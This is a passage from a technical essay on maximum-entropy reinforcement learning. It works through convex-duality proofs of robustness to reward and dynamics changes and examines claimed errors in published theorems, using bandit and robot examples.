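Suppose an event has probability 0.731. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who announces 0.731 loses 0.582 on average, and one who announces 0.5 loses 0.693. The best forecaster announces the true probability, and the average loss is then the entropy of the distribution. A player who wants even the best forecaster to lose as much as possible therefore picks the distribution with the highest entropy.

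Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, made the forecaster an adversary of a reinforcement learning agent. They credit the version for conditional distributions, such as action choices that depend on the state, to Grünwald and Dawid and to later work by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey. The adversary knows the agent's policy and forecasts its action in each state with a distribution q(a|s). The agent collects its ordinary reward plus α times the forecaster's loss. Against the best forecast, this extra income is the entropy bonus. Equivalently, the adversary chooses the agent's reward function from the set

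r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − α log q(a|s), where q can be any policy

Eysenbach and Levine proved that the lowest return over this set equals the maximum-entropy objective, whatever policy the agent follows.

### The duality

Convex duality gives the same result and describes the set without mentioning a forecaster. Take a single state, and write Δ(a) = r(a) − r̃(a) for the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward of action a. A negative cut is a raise. For any policy that gives every action some probability,

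log Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) = log Σ π(a) exp(Δ(a)/α − log π(a))

≥ Σ π(a) (Δ(a)/α − log π(a))

= (1/α) Σ π(a)Δ(a) + H(π)

The second line uses Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when Δ(a)/α − log π(a) is the same for every action. Rearranging gives

H(π) = minimum over Δ of [ log Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) − (1/α) Σ π(a)Δ(a) ]

In mathematical terms, negative entropy is the convex conjugate, or Fenchel dual, of log-sum-exp. The derivation of the soft policy used the same inequality but fixed the values and varied the policy. Here we fix the policy and minimise over reward changes, which gives the entropy.

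Now let the adversary make any cuts that satisfy α log Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ c, for some cap c. By the inequality, the agent's expected loss Σ π(a)Δ(a) is at most c − αH(π), and the cuts Δ(a) = α log π(a) + c reach that limit. Hence

minimum over allowed r̃ of Σ π(a)r̃(a) = Σ π(a)r(a) + αH(π) − c

and the worst-case reward is r̃(a) = r(a) − α log π(a) − c. With c = 0 this is Eysenbach and Levine's result, with the forecast q equal to π.

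The adversary cuts the rewards of common actions the most and may even raise those of rare ones. Raising a reward can help the adversary because it frees room under the cap for a deeper cut elsewhere, and the agent seldom collects the raised reward.

### A set that does not depend on the policy

In a whole decision process, the cap c applies to each state separately. Changing the rewards does not change the transitions, so for a given policy the adversary cannot affect how often the agent visits each state. It can therefore minimise the expected reward state by state, and the policy's lowest return is the maximum-entropy objective minus c/(1−γ).

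This set is the same for every policy, as the robust objective requires. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* starts from a different set, which caps only the average of the log-sum-exp over the states that the policy visits. That set changes with the policy, and the adversary can exceed the cap in a few states by staying below it in others. The paper introduces the state-by-state set as a smaller set with a weaker adversary.

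However, the weaker adversary can do just as much damage. In each state, the adversary can reduce the expected reward by at most that state's cap minus αH(π). Raising the cap by 0.1 in a state that the agent visits half the time uses another 0.05 of the budget per step, which the adversary has to offset by lowering the caps in other states. Moving the budget between states therefore doesn't increase the total damage, and both sets give the same minimum for every policy.

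### A bandit with two arms

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the result with a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the soft policy chooses the first action with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269. Its expected reward is 1.731 and its entropy is 0.582, which add up to 2.313.

With c = 0, the worst-case reward is also 2.313 on both arms, which is higher than either arm's nominal reward. A cap of c = α log|A| gives a more natural set. When no reward is changed, the log-sum-exp equals log|A|, so this is the smallest cap for which the set includes the nominal reward. For two arms at α = 1, this cap is 0.693, and the worst-case return becomes 2.313 − 0.693 = 1.620.

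| Probability of first arm | Nominal return | Worst-case rewards of the two arms | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.307 and unlimited | 1.307 |
| 0.9 | 1.900 | 1.412 and 2.609 | 1.532 |
| 0.731 (soft policy) | 1.731 | 1.620 and 1.620 | 1.620 |
| 0.5 | 1.500 | 2.000 and 1.000 | 1.500 |

If an agent always picks the first arm, the adversary can lower that arm's reward from 2 to just above 1.307, a loss of almost 0.693. It gets closer to 1.307, without reaching it, by raising the unused arm's reward further. If the agent picks each arm with equal probability, the adversary's best choice is to leave the rewards at 2 and 1. The soft policy has the highest worst-case value. Its worst-case rewards are the same on both arms, because if one arm had a higher reward, the agent could gain by picking it more often.

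The same thing happens over many steps. For the soft-optimal policy, α log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q and V are the soft values. Substituting this into the formula for the worst-case reward gives

r̃(s,a) = V(s) − γ · (average over s′ of V(s′)) − c

In the discounted sum of these rewards along a path, each −γV(s′) cancels the V of the next state, leaving V of the first state minus c/(1−γ). Every policy therefore earns the same return under this reward.

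### Carrying the budget through

So far the cap has been just large enough to admit the nominal reward. Adding a budget ε makes it c = ε + α log|A|, which is the same as requiring

α log( (1/|A|) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ) ≤ ε

in every state. The agent's worst-case reward per step is then

Σ π(a)r(a) − α KL(π‖uniform) − ε

Ashlag and colleagues give this return for the entropy bonus in their comparison of regularisers, where they treat the discounted state frequencies as summing to 1. Their formula for the reward that produces it, r(s,a) − α log π(a|s) − ε, seems to be missing a −α log|A| term. In the bandit with ε = 0, the formula gives both arms a reward of 2.313, but the return they give is 1.620.

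The budget also affects Theorem 4.1, the main reward theorem of *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, as readers can check from the following calculation. The theorem takes α = 1 and caps the average total of log Σ exp(Δ) over an episode of T steps at some ε > 0. (The paper writes an integral, which becomes a sum when there are finitely many actions.) The theorem states that, for every policy, the minimum return over the rewards that meet this cap equals the maximum-entropy objective. By the derivation above, the minimum equals that objective minus ε, so the two can be equal only at ε = 0. The proof replaces the cap with a penalty, which is valid, but the penalty should be the log-sum-exp minus ε, and the proof omits the ε.

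Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) include the −ε when they state the result in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The two versions differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy, so the same policy is best under both and the theorem's practical conclusion still holds.

At ε = 0, however, the theorem's set leaves out the nominal reward, for which the average total is T log|A|. In the state-by-state version, the condition becomes Σ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ 1, which forces every cut to be negative, so every reward in the set is higher than the nominal one for every action. Eysenbach and Levine noted this in 2019, calling the rewards in their set "easier" than the original. We learn little about reward bias from a guarantee that covers only improvements, so from here on we use the set with log|A| in the cap.

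(With continuous actions, the logarithm of the action space's volume replaces log|A|. If that volume is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the nominal reward can lie inside the set even at ε = 0.)

The same constant, log|A|, explains why two results about temperature appear to contradict each other. Eysenbach and Levine found, to their surprise, that a higher temperature shrinks the set. Ashlag and colleagues proved that a higher temperature enlarges it for state entropy, and they expect the same for the entropy bonus. Both are right about their own sets. Without log|A| in the cap, the adversary in the two-armed case must raise the rewards of both arms by α log 2 before it can cut anything. That raise is 0.69 at α = 1 and 1.39 at α = 2. With log|A| in the cap, the same amounts are the most it can cut from one arm.

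Raising the budget from 0 to ε lowers every reward in the set by ε, so the soft policy at a given temperature has the best worst case for every budget. A larger budget lowers the guaranteed return without changing the policy, and only the temperature affects how much the agent hedges between actions.

### Which rewards are in the set

In the state-by-state set, no action's reward can fall by more than ε + α log|A|, because no term in a sum of exponentials can be larger than the sum. With three actions and α = 0.1, this limit is ε + 0.11.

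The set is even more restrictive than this limit suggests, because the average cut over the actions cannot exceed ε, again by Jensen's inequality. At ε = 0, the adversary can therefore lower one action's reward only if it raises another's. But a typical biased reward is too high for one action and correct for the rest. Correcting it takes one cut and no raises, so the corrected reward lies outside the set unless ε is positive.

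Suppose the three actions have nominal rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, but the first is really worth 0.5. At α = 0.1, the true reward is in the set only if ε is at least 0.1 × log((e⁵ + 2)/3) = 0.391. At that ε, the guaranteed return is 1.031 − 0.110 − 0.391 = 0.530. The soft policy earns 0.608, because it chooses the second action 27% of the time. Always choosing the second action would earn 0.9.

As the temperature falls, the condition approaches a cap of ε on the cut to each action's reward, and as the temperature rises, it approaches a cap of ε on the average cut. Ashlag and colleagues prove both limits for state entropy, and the same calculation works here.

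An example with continuous actions shows how much the largest cut matters. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* considers actions between −10 and 10 and a reward that includes a penalty (a − a*)² for straying from a desired action a*. The adversary moves the desired action by δ and also halves the weight of the penalty. If a* is well inside the range, completing the square gives a log-sum-exp of about δ² + 0.92. (The paper has an extra log 20, apparently a slip, which does not alter its conclusion that the tolerated shift grows like √ε.)

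Suppose the adversary moves the desired action from 0 to 1 without weakening the penalty. The log-sum-exp rises from 1.9 to 20.3. Nearly all of the increase comes from actions near −10, whose reward falls by up to 21, even though a sensible agent would never take them. A modest error about the best action can therefore put the reward far outside the set.

The set of rewards is not literally a KL ball, even though the worst-case return contains a KL term, because a reward function is not a probability distribution. Robust reinforcement learning does use KL balls, but around transition probabilities. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the set of next-state distributions whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most some κ. The adversary's best choice in that set multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential factor that favours low-value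 states. For rewards, by contrast, exponentials define the set and the KL divergence appears in the worst-case return.

There is a way to give the phrase some meaning. Turn the cuts into a probability distribution q, with q(a) proportional to exp(Δ(a)/α). The condition for belonging to the set becomes

(average cut over the actions) + α KL(uniform‖q) ≤ ε

If the reward changes leave the average reward over the actions unchanged, the condition restricts q, the distribution built from those changes, to a KL ball of radius ε/α around the uniform distribution. This ball does not describe the whole set of allowed reward changes, because lowering every reward by ε uses up the entire budget while q stays uniform.

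### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

Liu and colleagues also object that, when reward error is measured this way, an uncertainty set can contain many rewards that amount to the same task. For example, potential-based reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along a path, as they did for the worst-case reward, so every policy's return changes by the same constant and the ranking of policies stays the same.

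The state-by-state set can also include one version of a task and exclude another. Suppose an agent always moves from state s to state s′, and γ = 0.9. Lowering all rewards in s by 9 and raising all rewards in s′ by 10 changes no policy's return from s, but the state-by-state set excludes the new reward unless ε is at least 9. In the set that caps only an average, the two changes cancel for an agent that starts in s. The two sets therefore contain different rewards, even though they give the same worst-case return.

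Liu and colleagues propose replacing each reward with a standard representative of its class, and they prove that this does not change any policy's worst-case return. In practice, they train a neural network to find the potential Φ, then subtract the shaping term before each policy update. On eight simulated control tasks and games, agents with an entropy bonus earned 9% to 38% more of the original reward with this step.

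That gain cannot come from a better worst case, because shaping shifts the maximum-entropy objective by the same constant for every policy. With exact optimisation, the agent would learn the same policy with or without the step. More likely, the altered reward is easier to learn from.

### What the guarantee promises

*Viability of Future Actions* summarises earlier results as showing that entropy preserves a high return when the reward or the dynamics change. For rewards, the duality gives a lower bound on what the policy earns. Under any reward in the set, it earns at least its nominal reward minus α KL(π‖uniform) minus ε per step. Whether this bound is high depends on the problem.

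Every policy has a floor, even one trained badly or without entropy. A deterministic policy has the largest possible KL term, α log|A|, so its floor is α log|A| + ε below its nominal reward. The optimal soft policy's floor is higher than the ordinary optimal policy's by exactly the difference between the soft and ordinary values. This difference is 2.313 − 2 = 0.313 in the bandit and only 0.031 in the problem with three actions at α = 0.1. In general it is at most α log|A|/(1−γ).

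The agent can also stay above its floor and still do much worse than the best policy for the altered reward. In the bandit, suppose the second arm's true reward is 101 and the first arm's is still 2. The set allows any increase in reward, so it includes this case even at ε = 0. The soft policy averages 28.6, far above its floor of 1.620, but always choosing the second arm would give 101.

Eysenbach and Levine show that for any set of rewards a designer has in mind, some training reward makes the soft policy robustly optimal over that set. Their construction uses the logarithm of the robust policy as the training reward, so the designer has to know the robust policy already.

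They also offer a more useful method, which is to choose a training reward r* that satisfies Σ exp(r*(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1 in every state for every reward r′ in the designer's set. By the duality at α = 1, the maximum-entropy objective for r* is then a lower bound on the worst case over that set, and one can search for the r* and policy that maximize this bound.

Suppose the rewards of two arms are either 2 and 1 or 1 and 2. The best r* is 0.687 on both arms, which is below every reward the designer considers possible. The soft policy picks each arm half the time, so its entropy is 0.693 and the method guarantees a return of 0.687 + 0.693 = 1.380. The policy's true worst case is 1.5, the best any policy can achieve here. On ten random bandits with five arms and five possible reward functions each, Eysenbach and Levine's method reached an average of 91% of the best possible worst case. Choosing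 arms uniformly reached 60%, and maximising each arm's lowest reward reached 56%.

The formula for the entropy bonus determines the set of rewards it protects against by default. Protecting against a set chosen for other reasons requires training with a different, more pessimistic reward.

### Other penalties and other sets

Entropy is one of many regularisers that work this way. *Regularized Policies Are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) applies Fenchel duality to a general class of them and shows that the best policy for the regularised objective is also optimal for ordinary reinforcement learning under a worst-case reward. For the entropy bonus, this optimality does not distinguish the soft policy from any other, because every policy is optimal under the soft policy's worst-case reward.

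Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the sets for KL penalties and for a wider family of divergences. With a KL penalty towards a reference policy π_ref, the condition on the cuts becomes α log Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ ε. The largest possible cut to an action is then ε + α log(1/π_ref(a)). At α = 1 and ε = 0, this is 4.6 for an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time and 0.11 for one it takes 90% of the time. The penalty therefore protects mainly against overrating actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

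In *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) start with a set of allowed reward changes and derive the matching penalty. If the adversary may change the rewards in a state by any amounts whose squares add up to at most ρ², the worst-case expected reward is the original expected reward minus ρ times the Euclidean length of the policy, √(Σ π(a)²).

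In the bandit with rewards 2 and 1, this penalty leaves the agent deterministic for any ρ up to 1. At ρ = 2, the agent chooses the first arm 69% of the time. An entropy bonus makes the agent randomise at every positive temperature, so whether a robust agent should act randomly at all depends on the shape of the set of rewards. For uncertain transitions, Derman and colleagues obtain a penalty that, unlike the entropy bonus, also depends on the value function.

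## The argument that entropy protects against changed dynamics

The worst-case argument for rewards works because changing the rewards does not change which states the agent visits. An adversary who changes the transition probabilities can steer the agent into states it rarely saw in training, so the argument needs an extra step. Theorem 4.2 of *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* treats a change in the dynamics as a reduction in reward, then applies the same duality.

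Ben Eysenbach gives the intuition in a blog post on *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. An agent that acts randomly adds noise to its own training, so it practices recovering from disturbances. It also learns many ways of doing the task, so if an obstacle later blocks one route, it will sometimes get past by taking another, whereas an agent that always took the blocked route will hit the obstacle.

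### The theorem

The theorem considers episodes of T steps without discounting, a temperature of 1 and a reward r(s,a) that is always positive. The designer wants a high worst-case return on r but trains the agent on a different reward, which the paper calls pessimistic:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(P(·|s,a))

The last term is the entropy of the next state, given the current state and action. If the environment is equally noisy everywhere, this term is a constant and the designer can ignore it.

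Let P̃ be the altered dynamics. The paper measures how far they are from P in a state s by

D(s) = log Σ P(s′|s,a) / P̃(s′|s,a)

where the sum runs over all actions a and all next states s′. (For continuous actions and states it is an integral.) The uncertainty set contains every P̃ for which D(s), added up over an episode, averages at most ε when the agent follows its policy under the nominal dynamics. Since only the total counts, the adversary can change a few states a lot or many states a little.

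Write J(π; P, r) for the expected sum of rewards and entropy bonuses under policy π, dynamics P and reward r. The theorem states that, for some ε > 0,

minimum over P̃ in the set of J(π; P̃, r) ≥ T · exp( J(π; P, r̄) )

The right-hand side increases with J(π; P, r̄), so maximum-entropy training on r̄ under the nominal dynamics maximises a lower bound on the policy's worst-case performance on r.

### How the proof works

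Let R be the total reward in an episode. An episode's probability under P̃ is its probability under P multiplied by the ratios P̃/P of all its transitions, because the policy's own probabilities are the same in both cases. These ratios are called importance weights, and they turn an average over altered episodes into an average over nominal ones:

E_P̃[R] = E_P[ R · Π P̃(s′|s,a)/P(s′|s,a) ]

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

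log E_P̃[R] ≥ E_P[log R] − E_P[ Σ log( P(s′|s,a)/P̃(s′|s,a) ) ]

A second use of the same inequality splits log R into one term per step:

log R ≥ log T + (1/T) Σ log r(s,a)

The agent now moves under the nominal dynamics, and everything the adversary does appears as a cut of Δ = log(P/P̃) to the reward (1/T) log r. The condition on the set has a familiar form too, because D(s) is the log-sum-exp of these cuts. The only difference from the reward case is that the sum runs over pairs of an action and a next state. By the duality, the expected total cut is at most

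ε − E_P[ Σ ( H(π(·|s)) + H(P(·|s,a)) ) ]

The first entropy is the usual bonus for random actions, and the second is the extra term in r̄. Putting the pieces together gives

minimum over P̃ in the set of E_P̃[R] ≥ T · exp( J(π; P, r̄) − ε )

The proof's bound includes a −ε that the theorem lacks, and it applies to the plain return, whereas the theorem has J on the left. Replacing the return with J keeps the bound valid when the actions are discrete, because the entropy bonus then only adds to the return.

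### The missing budget

The paper's reward theorem also omits ε, but there the omission only shifts the guaranteed return by ε. Here ε belongs inside an exponential, so omitting it multiplies the guarantee by e^ε.

For example, suppose the delivery robot makes a single move, so T = 1. It has two actions, and each leaves it on the path with probability 0.9 and on the grass with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 on the path and 0.5 on the grass. (The reward here depends on the state reached, which doesn't affect the proof.) The average log reward is −0.069 and the next state's entropy is 0.325. If the robot picks each action half the time, its policy entropy is 0.693, so J(π; P, r̄) is 0.949 and the theorem guarantees e^0.949 = 2.58. But under any dynamics, the robot can receive at most 1, or 1.69 with its entropy bonus.

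The theorem is only that a suitable ε exists, and here that can be true only if the set is empty. The set is empty for small budgets. Because no probability exceeds 1, the ratios P/P̃ for each action add up to at least 1, so D(s) is at least log|A| whatever the adversary does. In the example, the smallest D is log 3.2 = 1.16. The adversary reaches it by raising the chance of ending on the grass from 10% to 25%, so the dynamics closest to the nominal ones by this measure are noisier than the nominal ones.

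When the dynamics are unchanged, every ratio is 1 and D(s) is log(|A||S|), where |S| is the number of possible next states. The set includes the dynamics that the agent trained on only if the budget is at least this large in every step. In the example, the minimum budget is ε = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

| Policy | Guarantee as stated | Guarantee with ε = log 4 subtracted | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
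| Each action half the time | 2.583 | 0.646 | 0.750 |
| Always the first action | 1.291 | 0.323 | 0.702 |

The guarantee is valid for both policies once the budget is subtracted. For a fixed ε, this correction lowers every policy's guarantee by the same factor, so training on r̄ is still justified, but the original value of the guarantee no longer holds.

Ashlag and colleagues mention that earlier formulations of the reward result neglect either the temperature or the budget. Their proof also shows that the multiplier on the adversary's constraint, which converts the cap into a penalty, equals 1 for every budget ε. The corrected bound therefore holds for every ε, not just one determined by duality.

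### What Lemma 4.3 adds

The paper recognises that a theorem about "some ε" would be empty if that ε could be zero. Lemma 4.3 addresses this by solving for the budget. At the adversary's optimum the constraint holds with equality, and the paper derives

ε = E_P[ Σ ( −log P̃(s′|s,a) − log π(a|s) ) ]

For discrete states, the first term is never negative, so ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. This result supports the blog post's claim that weighting entropy more heavily protects against a larger set of disturbances.

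However, the set is usually empty when the budget equals the policy's entropy. The budget must be at least log|A| per step for the set to contain anything, and only a uniform policy has that much entropy. A nearly deterministic policy has an entropy close to zero, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing about ε.

Something else happens when we substitute the lemma's ε into the corrected bound. The policy entropy in J(π; P, r̄) cancels against the policy entropy in ε. The two remaining terms, the entropy of the next state and the average of −log P̃, combine into a KL divergence, and the result is

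T · exp( average log reward − expected total of KL(P‖P̃) )

The proof had already reached this inequality after applying Jensen's inequality twice, before it introduced entropy. The lemma gives a more random policy a larger ε, but the larger set exactly cancels what the entropy bonus added to the guarantee.

### The normalising constant

The altered transition probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. According to the paper's proof, one can ignore this requirement because adding a suitable constant c(s,a) to any cuts Δ that violate it restores the sum and leaves the adversary's objective unchanged, since c(s,a) comes out of the log-sum-exp and cancels.

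The cancellation fails unless c(s,a) is the same for every action in a given state. The log-sum-exp sums over actions, so a term that differs between them cannot be taken out of the sum.

Without the requirement, the duality makes P/P̃ proportional to π(a|s)P(s′|s,a) at the adversary's best choice, so P̃ is proportional to 1/π(a|s) and does not depend on the next state. The values of P̃, summed over next states, give the same total for every action only if the policy is uniform. The adversary's choice is therefore a proper probability distribution for the robot that uses both actions equally, where it is a 50% chance of grass, but not for the robot that always takes the first action. For that second robot, enforcing the requirement raises the lower bound that the proof reaches after Jensen's inequality from 0.323 to 0.541.

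So the step is wrong as an equality, but the lower bound still holds, because dropping a requirement gives the adversary more choices and so cannot raise the minimum. Ashlag and colleagues use this reasoning in their proof for state entropy. They show that every allowed change in the dynamics corresponds to a member of the reward set, which is all the proof needs.

### What kind of adversary the entropy bonus stops

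The paper lists the unusual shape of its set as a limitation. Earlier work on robust reinforcement learning mostly uses other sets, such as those that limit a KL divergence. The paper leaves open how its set relates to these, and adds that maximum-entropy agents may not be robust over them.

The proof contains part of the answer. The expected total of the cuts log(P/P̃) is the expected total of KL(P‖P̃) along the agent's path. The duality therefore implies that every P̃ in the set satisfies

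expected total of KL(P‖P̃) ≤ ε − total entropy of actions and next states

This places the set inside a KL ball that shrinks as the policy becomes more random. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the entropy cannot exceed ε if the set has any members. The corrected guarantee is then at most T times the exponential of the average log reward. Entropy can offset some of the budget, but it cannot raise the guarantee above the level that the nominal rewards determine.

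Now suppose a designer starts with a KL ball of fixed size κ, the same for every policy. The inequality from before the duality step guarantees at least T · exp(average log reward − κ), and it holds for deterministic policies as well as random ones. The policy that maximises this guarantee is the one with the highest expected log reward, and no entropy bonus appears. (The direction matters here. The more common KL ball limits KL(P̃‖P), with the altered dynamics first.)

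Entropy enters the theorem because D(s) sets a single limit on the combined changes to all the actions in a state, including actions that the agent never takes. In the example, the adversary facing the deterministic robot sets the unused action to the value that uses the least of this limit and applies the rest to the other action, which raises the chance of grass there to 60%. Against the robot that mixes, it can reach only 50% on each action. If each action had its own limit, with its ratios adding up to at most 2, the adversary would reach 50% against either robot, and both would have a worst case of 0.750. The entropy bonus is therefore useful against an adversary who can change one action less in order to change another more.

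### The linear-Gaussian example

The paper works through one example with numbers. States and actions lie between −10 and 10, the next state is As + Ba plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the reward is s². The noise is the same everywhere, so the pessimistic reward is (2/T) log|s| plus a constant. The adversary shifts the next state by β and raises the standard deviation to √2. According to the paper, these changes are in the set if

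β²/2 + log(8√π) + log 20 ≤ ε

where we read ε as the budget for one step. The constants add up to 5.65. They contain a slip, because the ratio of the two densities brings in a factor of √2 and the paper uses 2, then doubles the result again when it simplifies. The first logarithm should be log √(8π), which makes the total 4.61. The tolerated shift still grows like √ε.

Unchanged dynamics have D = log(20 × 20) = 5.99, which is more than 4.61. The smallest budget that includes them also allows the adversary to shift the next state by up to 1.66, if it adds the extra noise.

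Without the extra noise, a shift would make D infinite, as the paper observes, because the ratio of two equally wide Gaussians grows without limit in one direction. If we take the range of the states into account, D is finite but still large. With the expected next state at 0, a shift of 1 without added noise gives a D of 13.5. The blog post describes the set as all shifts of the expected next state smaller than ε, which leaves out both the square root and the noise.

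In this example, the guarantee also falls quickly as the episode gets longer. Each step's next-state entropy is 1.42, and the policy's entropy is at most log 20 = 3.00, so their sum is at least 1.58 below the required 5.99. Each step therefore multiplies the guarantee by 0.21 or less. After ten steps, even for an agent that acts completely at random, the guarantee is at most about one seven-millionth of what the average log reward alone would give.

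### Obstacles lie outside the set

The ratio P/P̃ is infinite if a transition that was possible in training has become impossible. An obstacle makes every transition that used to pass through it impossible. If the agent ever visits the neighbouring states, D is infinite there, and no finite budget includes the new environment. The theorem therefore does not cover the blocked route in the blog post's intuition or the obstacle that the paper's simulations add after training.

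The same problem arises in any deterministic simulator, where each action leads to one next state with certainty. P̃ must still give that state nonzero probability, so the adversary can make the outcome random but cannot replace it with a different certain outcome. If a designer changes the mass of a robot's arm, every movement ends in a slightly different state, and the new dynamics lie outside the set no matter how small the change is.

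This also limits the paper's argument that the theorem covers changes in the reward and the dynamics together. In that argument, the reward is part of the agent's observation, so changing the reward changes the dynamics. But if the original reward for each state and action was a fixed number, changing it to a different fixed number makes the old observation impossible, and D is again infinite.

### Which reward the guarantee is about

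Even for changes inside the set, the guarantee covers agents trained on r̄, but most agents are trained on r. The paper acknowledges this and lists r̄ among its limitations because the entropy of the next state is hard to estimate in most environments.

That entropy term also changes what the agent prefers, because the theorem divides the log reward by T but not the entropy. Suppose T = 100 and the agent chooses between an action with reward 1 and a certain outcome, and an action with reward 0.5 that leads to either of two equally good states with equal probability. The pessimistic rewards are 0 and 0.686, so the soft policy picks the noisier, lower-reward action 67% of the time. This makes sense in the proof because the adversary can do less damage where the next state is already unpredictable. But a designer who worries about unreliable dynamics may want the agent to prefer predictable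 outcomes.

Even without this term, dividing by T is equivalent to training on log r at temperature T. If two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.5 and lead to the same state, the soft policy picks the better one with probability 67% when T = 1 and 50.2% when T = 100. For long episodes, the policy with the best guarantee hardly responds to the reward. An early version of the paper recommends running maximum-entropy training on log r without the division. This produces a more sensible policy, but the theorem does not cover it.

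The theorem also gives an agent trained in the ordinary way on some reward g a guarantee for the reward r whose pessimistic version is g. If the next state's entropy is constant, r is proportional to exp(Tg). At T = 100, r is then about 22,000 times as large for a step with g = 1.0 as for a step with g = 0.9. An agent that gets g = 1.0 once in a thousand steps and 0 otherwise therefore has an average r about 22 times as high as one that always gets 0.9. So an agent can have a high guaranteed average of exp(Tg) and still do poorly on g.

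The rewards must also be positive, because the logarithm of zero or a negative number is undefined. This rules out tasks that give a reward only at the goal, unless the designer adds a positive amount to the reward at every step. The paper treats discounting as a chance that the episode ends, which is harder to do with positive rewards because the final state normally gives a reward of zero. Adding a large enough constant makes all rewards positive, but it also changes how much they differ in r̄. Rewards of −1 and −2 become 2 and 1 if we add 3, and their logarithms differ by 0.69. If we add 103, the logarithms differ by only 0.01.

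Applied work can easily overlook these conditions. In *Single agent robust deep reinforcement learning for bus fleet control*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2025) use Soft Actor-Critic to decide how long buses should wait at stops to avoid bunching. They cite Theorem 4.2 as a reason to expect robustness to uncertain travel times. Their reward consists entirely of penalties for uneven or off-schedule gaps between buses, so it is never positive and log r is undefined. The training simulator also includes the random travel times, so an agent trained without the entropy term would learn to handle them too.

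Zhang and colleagues also describe the bound as tight, arguing that the gaps in Jensen's inequality shrink once the average reward stabilizes. Steady rewards do shrink the gap in the second use of the inequality, but the gap in the first use depends on how much the importance weights vary between episodes, which the adversary controls.

### A version with the constants in place

Ashlag and colleagues reworked the proof for state entropy, the entropy of the distribution of states that the agent visits. They compare how often the agent visits each state under the nominal and the altered dynamics. Write d(s) and d̃(s) for these frequencies, scaled to add up to 1. Their set contains all dynamics for which

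α log( (1/|S|) Σ ( d(s)/d̃(s) )^(1/α) ) ≤ ε

and they prove that the average reward per step is then at least

exp( average log reward + α(H(d) − log|S|) − ε )

The budget is now inside the exponential, and the factor 1/|S| makes the distance zero when nothing has changed. Comparing visit frequencies requires one importance weight for the whole problem, whereas Theorem 4.2 requires one for every step, so the log reward keeps its full weight and the guarantee does not shrink exponentially with the length of the episode. Rewards must still be positive, and the set still excludes changes that prevent the agent from reaching a state it used to visit.

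In this version, adding the entropy of the actions weakens the guarantee unless the policy is uniform. Ashlag and colleagues show that including it at the same temperature leaves the set of altered dynamics unchanged but lowers the exponent by α times the average gap between log|A| and the policy's entropy. Suppose a robot spends 90% of its time on the path and 10% on the grass, with the same rewards as before, α = 1 and ε = 0. State entropy alone guarantees 0.646 for any policy with these frequencies. With action entropy added, the guarantee stays at 0.646 for a uniform policy but falls to 0.323 for a deterministic one.

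Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight, so a lower guarantee from their proof method does not mean a lower worst-case return. They say they cannot rule out that action entropy helps in some settings.

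## How entropy keeps an agent safe in some tasks and misleads it in others

Worst-case bounds limit how low an agent's return can fall, but they do not describe its behaviour. Supporters and critics of the entropy bonus agree that it makes a state's soft value rise with the number of acceptable actions there. If k actions are each worth q and the others are far worse, the soft value is about q + α log k.

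Suppose state A has four actions worth 1 each, while state B has one action worth 2 and three worth −10. An ordinary agent values A at 1 and B at 2, so it chooses B. At temperature α = 1, the soft values are 2.39 for A and 2.00 for B, so a soft agent prefers A. It prefers B when α is below about 0.72. Whether A is the wiser choice depends on how reliably the agent can carry out the one good action in B.

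### Keeping away from states with few safe actions

*Viability of Future Actions* applies this effect to safety. Its theory covers finite, deterministic decision processes with a set of failure states, such as the squares at the bottom of a cliff. An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away has no viable action left, even though it has not crashed.

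A safe policy can randomise only over viable actions, so its entropy in a state with m viable actions is at most log m. On a grid with four moves, an agent beside the cliff has three viable moves, which lowers the limit from 1.39 to 1.10. Moves towards such a square therefore become less attractive, which also lowers the entropy one square further out. The effect spreads outwards and weakens with distance.

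The paper measures a safe policy's robustness by its discounted total entropy and proves that this total never falls as the temperature rises. The proof compares the best policies at a low and a high temperature. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at the temperature it is optimized for. Adding these two inequalities cancels the rewards and shows that the high-temperature policy has at least as much entropy. The paper uses experiments to support the link between high entropy and tolerance of noisy actions, and leaves a proof to future work.

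In most applications, designers can't give the agent a list of viable actions, so they subtract a penalty p for failure instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe. A soft policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that, for any temperature and any δ > 0, if p is above some threshold, the soft policy gives each unviable action a probability of at most δ in every state where the agent can still avoid failure. A large enough p also brings the policy's probabilities for viable actions as close as desired to those of the best safe policy. If δ is small enough, the most likely action is always viable, so an agent that always takes it never fails.

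The proof compares two bounds. The soft value of an unviable action is at most u₁ + αu₂ − pu₃, where the constants depend on the problem and u₃ is positive. A viable action's value never drops below some constant v₁. The soft policy therefore keeps unviable actions below probability δ once

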